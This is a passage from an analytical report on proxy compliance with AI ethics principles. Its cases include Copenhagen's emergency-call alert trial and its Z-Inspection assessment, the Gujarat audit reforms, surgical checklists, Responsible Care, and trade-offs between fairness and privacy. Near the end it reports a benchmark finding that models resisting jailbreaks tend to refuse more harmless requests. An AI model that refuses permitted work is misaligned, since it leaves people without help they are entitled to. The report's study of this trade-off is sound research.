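None of the differences was statistically significant. The model again recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did across all the calls it processed (85.0% against 77.5%), but showing the dispatchers its alerts made no clear difference.

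The trial is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Its sample size was set to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with an effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7. If the observed gain of 2.6 points were real, dispatchers would recognise perhaps 20 more arrests a year in Copenhagen, which could be worthwhile for an alert that takes them a few seconds.

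### How a more sensitive model can change so little

The main reason is that the model and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same arrests. Without the alert, dispatchers missed 9.5% of the arrests that the model flagged. At that rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the group with alerts. They missed 22, so the alert may have helped in about eight cases, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

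In those 22 cases a correct alert was on the screen and the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. Unlike the Greek teachers, these dispatchers did not defer to the software, and that may have been reasonable. About four in five alerts were false, and the correct ones mostly concerned arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response. So when following an alert would have changed the dispatcher's response, the alert was correct only about once in 29 times.

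The alerts did not save much time either. They appeared about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, but dispatchers who saw an alert still took another 20 seconds to recognise it, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden.

Recognising an arrest does not always lead to resuscitation. With the alert, dispatchers recognised 93% of arrests but began giving instructions in only 65%. The trial did not measure survival. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that measuring it would have required running the trial at several emergency centres or for about eight years.

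### Z-Inspection, step by step

Zicari and colleagues used Z-Inspection, a method they had been developing since 2018. It examines a system together with the people and organisations around it, so it is "holistic" in all three senses, covering every principle, the conflicts between them, and the setting.

1. **Set-up.** The organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team and decide what the assessment will cover. This team included doctors, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. It kept Corti out of the analysis and did not sign a non-disclosure agreement, so it never saw the details of the model.
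2. **Scenarios of use.** In workshops with the Copenhagen researchers who owned the project, the team worked out who takes part in a call, what each person wants and what happens when an alert appears.
3. **Issues and tensions.** Members describe possible problems in their own words. They also look for tensions, where pursuing one value works against another.
4. **Mapping.** Members assign each issue to one of the Expert Group's four ethical principles and then to its seven requirements. Four working groups did this separately, and a workshop merged their results.
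5. **Verification.** The team checks claims about the system against evidence and ranks the issues by urgency.
6. **Recommendations.** The team advises the owner and, where necessary, monitors the system over time.

The team had so many specialists that ending the discussion was harder than finding issues. Mapping the issues to a fixed vocabulary forced them to agree on a list. For example, the team placed the concern that the training data covered too few languages and accents under fairness, then under "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", and finally under "avoidance of unfair bias".

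The team listed ten issues and nine tensions. It classed eight of the tensions as "true dilemmas", which any AI system for this problem would face. This seems too pessimistic in at least one case. The team saw a true dilemma between fairness and accuracy because the model might be accurate on average but work badly for minorities. Yet it also recommended training the model on more representative calls, which could improve accuracy for minority callers without reducing it for anyone else.

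### What the team found

The average figures can hide worse results for some callers. The developers trained the model only on Danish calls, and the team heard in a workshop that the model missed more arrests when the caller did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. Dispatchers sometimes also speak English or German, so they may do better than the model on these calls. The team had no error rates by language and no data on race or ethnicity, so it could not tell how large the problem was.

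It also heard that the model missed more arrests when the caller was not with the patient. But in the 2014 data, when the caller could not reach the patient at all, the model recognised 19 of 44 arrests and the dispatchers only 11. Both did badly, but the dispatchers did worse, so an alert may be most useful on these calls.

Other issues had little to do with accuracy:

- **Consent.** Callers did not know that AI was analysing their calls. The dispatchers gave written consent to take part in the trial, but patients and callers did not, and the regional ethics committee had waived the need for ethical approval. One can hardly ask someone for consent while their husband is dying. The team therefore raised the possibility of consulting the community beforehand or asking for consent afterwards.
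- **Responsibility.** It was unclear whether dispatchers should defer to an alert or needed to justify ignoring one. The software gives no reasons for its alerts, which makes either decision hard to defend. An injured patient would also struggle to prove that a proprietary model was defective.
- **Legal status.** The software had no CE marking as a medical device, although the team thought it very likely that it should count as one.
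- **The threshold.** The designers had deliberately favoured catching arrests over avoiding false alarms, but the team found no justification for the particular balance they chose.

The team made five preliminary recommendations. It advised the owner to add explanations to the alerts, to use more representative training data or warn dispatchers when the model is unreliable, and to involve patients and callers. It also advised studying how the dispatchers' questions affect the model and asking the authorities about the CE marking. The team suggested that an explanation might mention tone of voice or breathing sounds, but this would not work because the model uses only words.

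### What came from the trial and what came from the assessment

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| The alert did not significantly improve recognition | Trial |
| About four in five alerts were false | Trial |
| The model misses more arrests when callers don't speak Danish or have a heavy dialect | Assessment, without figures |
| Callers are unaware of the AI | Assessment |
| The software has no CE marking | Assessment |
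| Nobody has justified the balance between missed arrests and false alarms | Assessment |
| Dispatchers ignored alerts because they did not trust them | Suggested by both, tested by neither |

Discussion during the assessment could not have shown that the system lacked a clear benefit. The team learned this from the trial and confirmed it by reanalysing an anonymised version of the data. Even a larger trial would not have revealed the missing CE marking.

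The lack of benefit also does not fit well into the seven requirements. The team listed it eighth of ten, as "Utility of the System", and placed it under societal and environmental well-being, in the subcategory "Impact on Society at Large or Democracy". The technical robustness requirement includes accuracy, but the model was fairly accurate. None of the seven headings directly addresses whether people work better with the system than without it, which is arguably the first thing an emergency service should know.

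Neither study explains why dispatchers ignored correct alerts. Zicari and colleagues suggest that the reason may have been too many false alarms, the lack of explanations, the design of the alert, or a feeling that the software was there to expose dispatchers' mistakes. They then write in their first recommendation that the trial showed "an important lack of trust". But the trial recorded only what dispatchers did, so it can't show whether they distrusted the system. Interviews about the 22 missed arrests would have been a good way to start finding out.

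The 2021 article covers the work only up to the mapping and gives preliminary recommendations. The team left verification to a later paper, which does not seem to have appeared. Several of the article's findings, including the one about language, therefore remain concerns that nobody has checked.

### What happened to the system

The emergency service put the software into regular use in autumn 2020. The trial had ended the previous December, but its results were not yet public and the assessment was unfinished. Zicari and colleagues concluded that independent experts should be able to assess such a system before deployment.

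Region Hovedstaden, the regional government, describes the alert as permanent decision support in its 2021 catalogue of AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn*, under the heading "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". In the catalogue, Freddy Lippert, the director of the emergency service, says that the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. This reasonably describes what the model can do alone. But the catalogue does not mention that dispatchers in the trial did not recognise a significantly larger share of arrests when they had the software's help, although Lippert co-authored the trial. Neither study had measured whether the software saved lives.

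There seems to be no later public account of whether the alert is still in use or whether the service followed any of the recommendations. Evidence on such software is still limited. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes 59 studies, but only three are about recognising arrests or activating the emergency response, and two of those are the Copenhagen studies.

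Corti has since moved into recognising strokes. Præhospitalt Center, the emergency medical service of neighbouring Region Zealand, describes a Corti model that recognised 63% of calls about strokes, compared with 52.7% for staff. Like the 2019 study, this compares software with people. It does not show whether people would recognise more strokes with the software's help.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire department in Seattle, in the United States, has used live prompts from Corti's software since December 2023. The prompts encourage dispatchers to send less urgent callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. The department did not tell callers about the AI, so they were unaware of it, as callers in Copenhagen were. It had no figures to share on whether the software improved callers' outcomes. Because the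 use and the country are different, this case is weak evidence about the effect of the Copenhagen assessment.

### Does the method change what organisations do?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether organisations behave differently after a Z-Inspection or a similar assessment. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) states that the process has improved alignment with ethical principles and increased trust among stakeholders, but it cites work by Zicari and others who developed the method. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applies Z-Inspection to the design of a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes, which shows that the method is still in use. Recommendations made during design may be more likely to be adopted, since changes are easier before a system is in service. However, the paper does not show how the tool would have turned out without Z-Inspection.

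The method depends on the owner's cooperation. In Copenhagen, the owner supplied the data, explained the design and took part in the assessment. Two of the trial's authors, Blomberg and Christensen, are also among the 40 authors of the assessment. Zicari and colleagues describe it both as the work of an independent team and as a "self-assessment" conducted jointly with the owner. Without this cooperation, the team would probably have learned much less. But the assessment is not an independent audit in the strict sense, and the owner is free to ignore the advice. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that organisations which volunteer tend to be open to change. If so, the least willing organisations will probably never volunteer.

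The assessment also took a lot of expert time. Thirty people took part in general meetings, working groups and a consensus workshop, and they had still not verified the claims when they published. A hospital could do this for a system that handles every emergency call, but hardly for each piece of software it buys.

Z-Inspection gives no pass or fail verdict. Zicari and colleagues describe the result as information to help decision makers find appropriate trade-offs, and *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* calls the method's "resistance to simplifications" its strength. There is a good case for this, because a single score would have hidden the difference between a missing CE marking, which the owner could look into within weeks, and a possible language bias, which requires new data. A strict rule against deploying the alert without a significant improvement might also have deprived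 patients of a small but real benefit. However, without a pass mark the team never had to decide whether ten open issues and no demonstrated benefit were enough to recommend switching the alert off. The method's developers have also created a brand, "Z-Inspected", which a patient or a buyer could easily mistake for a pass.

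## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six cases involve different principles and very different stakes. For each, the table gives the evidence the organisation produced, what happened once people used the system, and how this became known.

| Case | Principle | Indicator | What happened in use | Gap | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring audits | Fairness | Published impact ratios | Unknown whether applicants get fairer treatment; most employers published nothing | Both | Researchers, by collecting and recalculating the audits; the State Comptroller, by rechecking 32 companies |
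| Cigna's refusals | Human oversight | A doctor's signature | Doctors signed refusals in batches; the number of wrong refusals is unknown | Policy-practice, if the plaintiffs are right | Journalists, from internal documents and former employees |
| Frontier AI developers | Safety and transparency | Published frameworks and risk reports | Grok undressed real people in images; the strength of most safeguards is unknown | Both | Users and campaigners, from public posts; METR, from internal reports |
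| EU AI Act | Nearly the whole set | The provider's own file and declaration | Unknown, because the high-risk duties have not started | Means-ends is the main risk | Nobody yet |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Fairness, within the whole set | Assessments, approvals and a bias test | The model flagged too many people, and its bias reversed | Means-ends | The city, through a pilot; journalists, through tests on the city's data |
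| Copenhagen's emergency calls | Safety, within the whole set | The model's accuracy | Alerts did not clearly help dispatchers | Means-ends | Researchers and the emergency service, through a randomised trial |

Comparing each organisation's conduct with its written policy would have revealed part of the trouble in New York, at Cigna and at xAI, but very little in Amsterdam or Copenhagen, where staff mostly did what they had said they would do.

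These cases over-represent failures, because journalists and researchers have little to write about when a sign-off prevents harm. They can therefore help explain how an organisation meets a principle only in form, but they can't show how often this happens. Three causes recur in the cases.

### The indicator is cheaper than the aim

In both the Cigna and New York cases, producing the indicator costs much less than doing the work it is supposed to reflect, so an organisation that needs only the indicator has an obvious reason to pay for nothing more. A Cigna director could reportedly sign a batch of refusals in seconds, at a small fraction of the cost of a full review. In New York, an auditor who lacked real data could generate random numbers for almost nothing.

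An indicator can be easy to use and still be reliable. A bathroom scale takes little effort to use, and it is a good indicator of weight because it is hard to get a lower reading without weighing less. An indicator becomes unreliable when someone can produce it without doing the work it stands for, as a reviewer can by signing off without doing the review.

This can happen without anyone cutting corners. In Copenhagen, measuring survival was impractical, so the researchers measured whether dispatchers recognised more cardiac arrests. The region's catalogue then used an even easier measure, the accuracy of the model by itself.

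A low price can be a sign that an audit is incomplete. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A full audit, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. A regulator could run the same check for AI by comparing what auditors charge with what the required tests would cost.

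### The measured party controls the evidence

Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their own auditors, as employers and vendors do in New York. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to find out how much this mattered. They left 240 factories under the old arrangement and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
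2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of factories just below the limit, but only 19% were there in the repeat measurements.

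Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them also audited factories under the old arrangement at the same time and reported less truthfully there, so the improvement came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors. The factories responded by polluting less, and Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015. Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, it's unclear from the trial how much each one contributed.

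None of the six AI cases has an arrangement like this. Under the AI Act, most providers will check their own files. METR reads what Anthropic agrees to show it, and even the journalists in Amsterdam relied on city staff to run their code. The external auditors that six AI developers have promised to engage by the end of 2026 will also work for the companies they examine.

Whoever controls the evidence can distort a result without lying. An employer in New York can lawfully publish figures pooled with other employers' that hide its own, and a vendor can stop testing at the first good result.

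Gujarat's reform would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can measure what comes out of a chimney, but a hiring tool's effects show up only in applicants' records, which the employer holds. A randomly assigned auditor would also need a legal right to those records. With that right, a second team could recalculate one audit in five from the raw data, much as the engineers repeated one reading in five.

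### Nobody with authority has to act on the result

In Gujarat, an honest report could lead to penalties. In the year before the trial, the regulator had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the factories. It reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and these factories reduced their emissions the most. If there had been no penalties, better audits might have produced better information without reducing pollution.

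In most of these cases, an unfavorable finding or objection did not oblige anyone to change the system or stop using it. New York's law lets an employer keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council asked the city to stop but could not force it to. The emergency service in Copenhagen did not have to reconsider its software when the trial found no clear benefit. Article 82 of the AI Act is the main exception, since an authority that finds a compliant system dangerous must require a correction.

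Bad evidence and inaction can reinforce each other. Before the reform, Gujarat's regulator considered the audits unreliable and reviewed them only cursorily, so auditors had little reason to measure properly. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, but the court refused.

A duty to act also gives organisations a stronger motive to hide bad results. If New York banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, more employers might decide that their software fell outside the law. *Null Compliance* makes a similar point about how much discretion a law should leave to the organisations it regulates. A duty to act therefore seems likely to work best where someone other than the regulated organisation controls the evidence.

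### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, express some of these incentives as a game between a provider and a deployer:

1. The provider chooses its system's *auditability*, *t*, which is how easily others can find evidence about it, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also chooses how much to reduce the probability of harm, *e*.
2. The deployer sees both choices. It adopts the system if *t* reaches a required level, *t̄*, and then decides how much to monitor it, *m*.
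3. Harm either occurs or does not. The provider's expected penalty depends on how likely it is that someone has evidence of the harm.

In the worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the provider does nothing. Most of the other parameters equal 1, which simplifies the equations:

probability of harm: *q* = 0.6 − *e*

probability of evidence: *p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*)

provider's costs: *t*²/2 + *e*²/2 + *q* × (*p* + Δ)

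deployer's costs: *m*²/2 + *q* × [1 − *p*/(1 + *s*)]

Here Δ is the strength of independent audit, and *s* is the cost of switching to another provider. The sale also brings each side fixed costs and benefits, but these don't affect these choices once the deployer has adopted the system.

Evidence helps the deployer only if the deployer can act on it, for instance by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. A deployer that has built its work around one system (*lock-in*) can't easily threaten to leave, so it gains less from monitoring and does less of it. With *s* = 9, evidence is worth a tenth as much to the deployer as it would be if switching were free.

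The provider offers exactly the required auditability, *t* = *t̄*, because it would lose the sale with less and earn no more money with more, since the deployer would buy the system anyway. Extra openness also costs something to provide and makes a penalty more likely, because the total chance of evidence rises even though the deployer monitors a little less.

Harm reduction has no required level. The provider increases it until a little more would cost as much as the penalties it avoids, which gives:

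*e* = 1 − exp(−*t̄* − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

The division by 1 + *m* reflects a side benefit for the provider. When it makes the system safer, the deployer has less reason to monitor, and the chance of a penalty falls further. With *t̄* set at 0.2, Burnat and Davidson get these results:

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Independent audit Δ | Monitoring *m* | Harm reduction *e* | Remaining probability of harm |
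|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The provider fully meets the auditability requirement in all three settings. In the first two, it also leaves substantial harm in place, although removing all of it would be best for society in this example. Burnat and Davidson call this combination *proxy compliance*. In the third, the deployer stops monitoring because no harm is left to find.

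The last row is zero because of the audit. By Burnat and Davidson's formula, an audit strength of about 0.42 would be enough to remove all the harm in this example, however hard it is to switch.

Raising the required auditability, *t̄*, also reduces harm in the model, so the model does not imply that documentation requirements are useless. With strong lock-in and no independent audit, raising *t̄* from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower the probability of harm to about 0.19 under the same equations, a bigger improvement than easier switching achieves.

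But this result depends on the model's assumption that auditability, *t*, always makes evidence easier to find. If the required documents did nothing to expose harm, as with the bank's log of signatures, *t* would drop out of the equation for *p*, the probability of harm would be about 0.51 under strong lock-in, and demanding more documents would only add to the provider's costs. The model therefore supports asking for more documents only if they help someone detect harm.

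All these figures are illustrative rather than estimated from data, and Burnat and Davidson's model has one provider, one period and fixed penalties. Burnat and Davidson also warn that outside audits can become a formality, in which case Δ is close to zero whatever the auditor's contract says.

The model also fits some of the cases badly. Amsterdam built its own system, so it had no provider to leave. In the example, the deployer bears the losses from harm, but an employer loses little when a tool wrongly rejects an applicant, and Cigna's refusals saved its clients money. A deployer that loses nothing from harm has no reason to monitor. The probability of harm in the example is then 0.42 at any switching cost, so making it easier to switch would not reduce it.

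Two other measures do not depend on how open the provider chooses to be. One is a duty to report incidents to a regulator, and the other is liability for the harm itself. In the model, both reduce harm, though Burnat and Davidson note that a reporting duty does little if companies under-report or the regulator does not follow up.

### Surgical checklists

Some formal requirements do change practice, and a well-known example is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a district hospital in Tanzania. At three points in an operation, staff confirm aloud that they have taken basic precautions. For example, they check the patient's identity and whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour before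 the first cut, and a nurse confirms that the count of needles and sponges is complete before the patient leaves the operating room.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Staff might also have taken more care because someone was watching, although the results were still significant after adjusting for whether an observer was in the room.

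The hospitals did much more than hand out a form. Each had a local leader, the support of its administration, and a trained data collector working full-time on the study. Before introducing the checklist, the researchers told each local leader where the hospital was falling short. They also recorded whether staff took six particular precautions. Staff took all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterwards. Even in this successful programme, staff omitted at least one precaution for more than four patients in ten, which a record of completed checklists might not have shown.

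After Ontario, Canada, made checklists compulsory in its hospitals, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. This may be partly because Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. In the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. But complications fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and one of the four hospitals was in Toronto, Ontario. A government can require every hospital to use a checklist more easily than it can provide local leaders, training and feedback.

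Other results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell by half but overall deaths did not change. Scotland did better than Ontario on a national scale. A 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, described in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Deaths did not fall similarly among patients who did not have surgery, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals probably does not explain the result. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, and it is hard to separate the checklist's effect from the programme's.

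### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and other accidents had damaged its reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

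The chemical industry's Responsible Care program closely resembles a modern set of responsible AI principles, and researchers could measure whether it worked because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. It found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies, and in some analyses members improved more slowly.

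Total emissions from the industry fell by almost half over the period. A member could therefore have published a large, real fall in its pollution, and a reader might have credited the programme. Only the comparison with non-members showed that this would be a mistake. The comparison is also imperfect because factories reported their own emissions, and members may have done so more carefully than non-members.

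King and Lenox blame opportunism. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others of their size and sector, and membership gave them some protection from criticism. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes.

They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and pointed to the nuclear industry, where a government regulator backed up the industry's own inspectors. The inspectors twice passed their findings to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and give members a forum for changing the rules.

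Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, which should have helped if the lack of outside checks was the main problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either.

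### What separates success from failure

The certification results are a useful warning for AI policy, because outside auditing is a common proposal. Gujarat's reform and Responsible Care both used outsiders, but only Gujarat's reform produced a measurable improvement. In Gujarat the outsiders measured pollution itself, other engineers checked their readings, and a regulator could close the factory. A certifier's finding that a company follows its management codes has much less evidence and enforcement behind it. These differences may explain the results, but the comparison does not prove it, because the two programmes operated in different countries and industries.

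Checklists succeeded without heavy penalties in the eight hospitals. One likely reason is that several items protect the patient directly. If a nurse gives an antibiotic because it is on the list, the patient is less likely to get an infection, whatever her motive. For such items, form and substance are nearly the same. Many items in an AI assessment, such as having a procedure against over-reliance, affect the outcome less directly.

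The staff also spoke the checks aloud in front of colleagues who could see whether they were true. A Cigna director signed alone.

Finally, Haynes and colleagues counted deaths and complications from the start, so they would have known if the list had failed. Few organisations that adopt AI principles keep an equivalent count. For a hiring tool, it might be the number of qualified applicants rejected, and for an insurer, the number of refusals that an independent doctor would reverse. These are harder to count than deaths, partly because people can disagree about who was qualified, but a sample of a few hundred cases would often show whether a safeguard had any effect.

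### When paperwork exposed the failure

The cases differ most in what the paperwork did. At Cigna, the signature replaced the medical judgement it was supposed to record. xAI's framework set precise limits for some dangers, while the company's image editor did things its own policy banned. The AI Act could lead to the same substitution as at Cigna if providers treat a complete file as the goal and authorities rarely check anything beyond it.

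In other cases, the documents helped people find the faults. Gerchick and colleagues used New York's published tables to recalculate employers' ratios, and METR found an error in Anthropic's written argument. In Amsterdam and Copenhagen, the organisations' own tests produced the disappointing results.

Each of these documents could have shown a bad result, such as a low selection rate or a trial that found no benefit. A signature log can't, because it looks the same whether or not the reviewers were careful. A document is also more useful if it includes the underlying counts, because readers can use them to recalculate a ratio but can do little to check the word "passed".

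Journalists used Cigna's internal figures to estimate how little time its doctors spent on each refusal, though the company disputes the result. Cigna had not produced those figures to demonstrate oversight. An organisation's ordinary operating data may often be better evidence than its compliance file, so an auditor with a right of access should probably ask for that data first.

Finding a failure did not always lead to correcting it. Amsterdam stopped its system after the pilot, while Copenhagen went on describing its software as permanent decision support after the trial. Copenhagen had less reason to stop, because its alerts might have had a small benefit and a dispatcher could ignore them, whereas a false flag in Amsterdam could bring investigators to someone's home. Amsterdam also had an official who would have had to defend the system to an elected council.

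## Whether assessing all principles together would prevent the failures

The argument for assessing all the principles together starts from the fact that a system can pass a separate test for each one and still treat people badly. But assessing them together would not directly make indicators harder to fake, stop the measured party from controlling the evidence, or oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

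### Passing each test separately

Suppose a hiring tool screens 400 applicants, with 100 in each combination of sex and origin:

| | Origin A | Origin B | Both origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Women | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both sexes | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

Men and women advance at the same rate, and so do people of origin A and origin B, so the tool has an impact ratio of 1.0 for sex and for origin. But men of origin A are three times as likely to advance as women of origin A, and the reverse is true for origin B.

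Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a more extreme example. A tool that selects every black man, every white woman and nobody else selects exactly half of each sex and half of each race. They found milder violations of the same kind when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common corrections for bias, including the reweighting that Amsterdam used, often satisfy a fairness test for each characteristic but fail it for combinations.

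Testing more combinations helps, but their number grows quickly. Eighteen yes/no characteristics define 262,144 groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group can be computationally very hard, although ordinary learning algorithms often find it in practice. An assessor also can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any imperfect tool is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong.

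They therefore measure unfairness to a group by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. In the hiring example, each combined group scores 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the tool would fail with a tolerance of 0.01. But if a group made up 1% of applicants, a tool could reject all of them and still pass, because the group would score only about 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004.

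This example is often a good reply to someone who offers two clean test results as proof of fairness. It is weaker support for assessing all the principles together, because it concerns only one principle, fairness. New York's auditors must report results for combinations of sex and race, so they would catch the problem without considering safety or privacy.

### How much the principles interfere with one another

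A better argument for joint assessment is that meeting one principle can make another harder to meet, or even to check. Privacy and fairness are the clearest example. LinkedIn has promised to use AI fairly, but it knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its American members, who volunteered it in a survey. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how the company tests its systems anyway:

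1. One team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups, using surname and location. It combines these estimates with the survey answers, after randomly changing some answers to protect the people who gave them.
2. Another team holds the AI system's results for each member.
3. The teams exchange encrypted data and decrypt only the totals.

Each member counts towards a group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. If *pᵢ* is that probability for member *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a good result and 0 otherwise, the group's rate is:

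Σ(*pᵢ* × *yᵢ*) / Σ*pᵢ*

If three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to an ethnic group, and the first and last get a good result, the group's estimated rate of good results is (0.9 + 0.1)/1.5, or 67%. This estimate can be biased, because surnames and addresses are imprecise guides to ethnicity. But LinkedIn uses the method on live systems, which shows that an organisation can reduce the conflict between privacy and fairness. New York's auditors couldn't use it to fill the gaps in their data, because the city does not let them infer applicants' race.

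The European Union has reduced the conflict by changing the law. Since July 2026, providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, have had a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They may do so only where strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the safeguards, which include deleting the data once the bias has been corrected.

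Protecting privacy can also affect how well a model works for different people. *Differential privacy* adds random noise, often during training, so that a model reveals little about whether any particular person's data went into it. The noise tends to do the most damage where the model has few examples to learn from. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), using six real datasets that included data on bank customers and criminal defendants. They divided people by a characteristic such as race and by whether the correct result for them was favourable. With the noise added, the share of people who correctly received a favourable result fell below 5% in some groups. Some fairness scores improved anyway, because the gap between groups narrows when the model serves all of them badly.

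An assessor who looked only at the privacy and fairness scores would see two improvements. The damage might not show up in overall accuracy either. When Suleymanov and colleagues applied bias corrections without the noise, overall accuracy changed by no more than 1–3%, but accuracy for individual groups changed by as much as 33%.

The size of the conflict varies a lot. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) measured the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions at several levels of privacy. On data about criminal defendants, the gap was 24 percentage points with strong privacy and 7 with weak privacy. On census data about income, it stayed between 16 and 22 points at every level. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces an earlier result in which a neural network became both private and fairer. The gap between groups shrank from 13.1 points to 4.8, while accuracy fell only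 from 84.1% to 83.0%. A simpler type of model, treated similarly, lost about nine points of accuracy.

Similar conflicts appear in language models. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor GPT-4o, but 21.7 points lower on privacy. Privacy scores fell by at least two points between successive generations in five of the seven model families compared. Gemini's score barely changed and Grok's rose slightly, so better models don't have to be worse at privacy. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the effects may now be different. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding safety instructions to a model's input could make older models less truthful and more biased, but affected newer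 and larger ones less.

In tests by Deniz and colleagues, models that better resisted *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests was −0.39. Privacy mostly had little correlation with anything else, averaging 0.13 regardless of sign, which looks more like independence than a trade-off. A good safety score is therefore a poor guide to privacy. This is a reason to test both, but not necessarily to weigh them against each other.

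These studies support looking at interactions, since a developer who fixes one problem may cause another. However, the researchers found the interactions with ordinary separate tests. They ran every test before and after a change, broke the results down by group, and compared them side by side. An organisation could do the same without asking anyone for an overall judgement of the system.

### Averages, long checklists and discretion

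A single judgement can also hide a failure. Suppose an assessor gives a system 0.95 each for fairness, transparency and safety, but 0.35 for privacy. The average is (3 × 0.95 + 0.35)/4 = 0.80, so the system passes if the pass mark is 0.75. The system would have failed if the assessor had required at least 0.6 on every principle.

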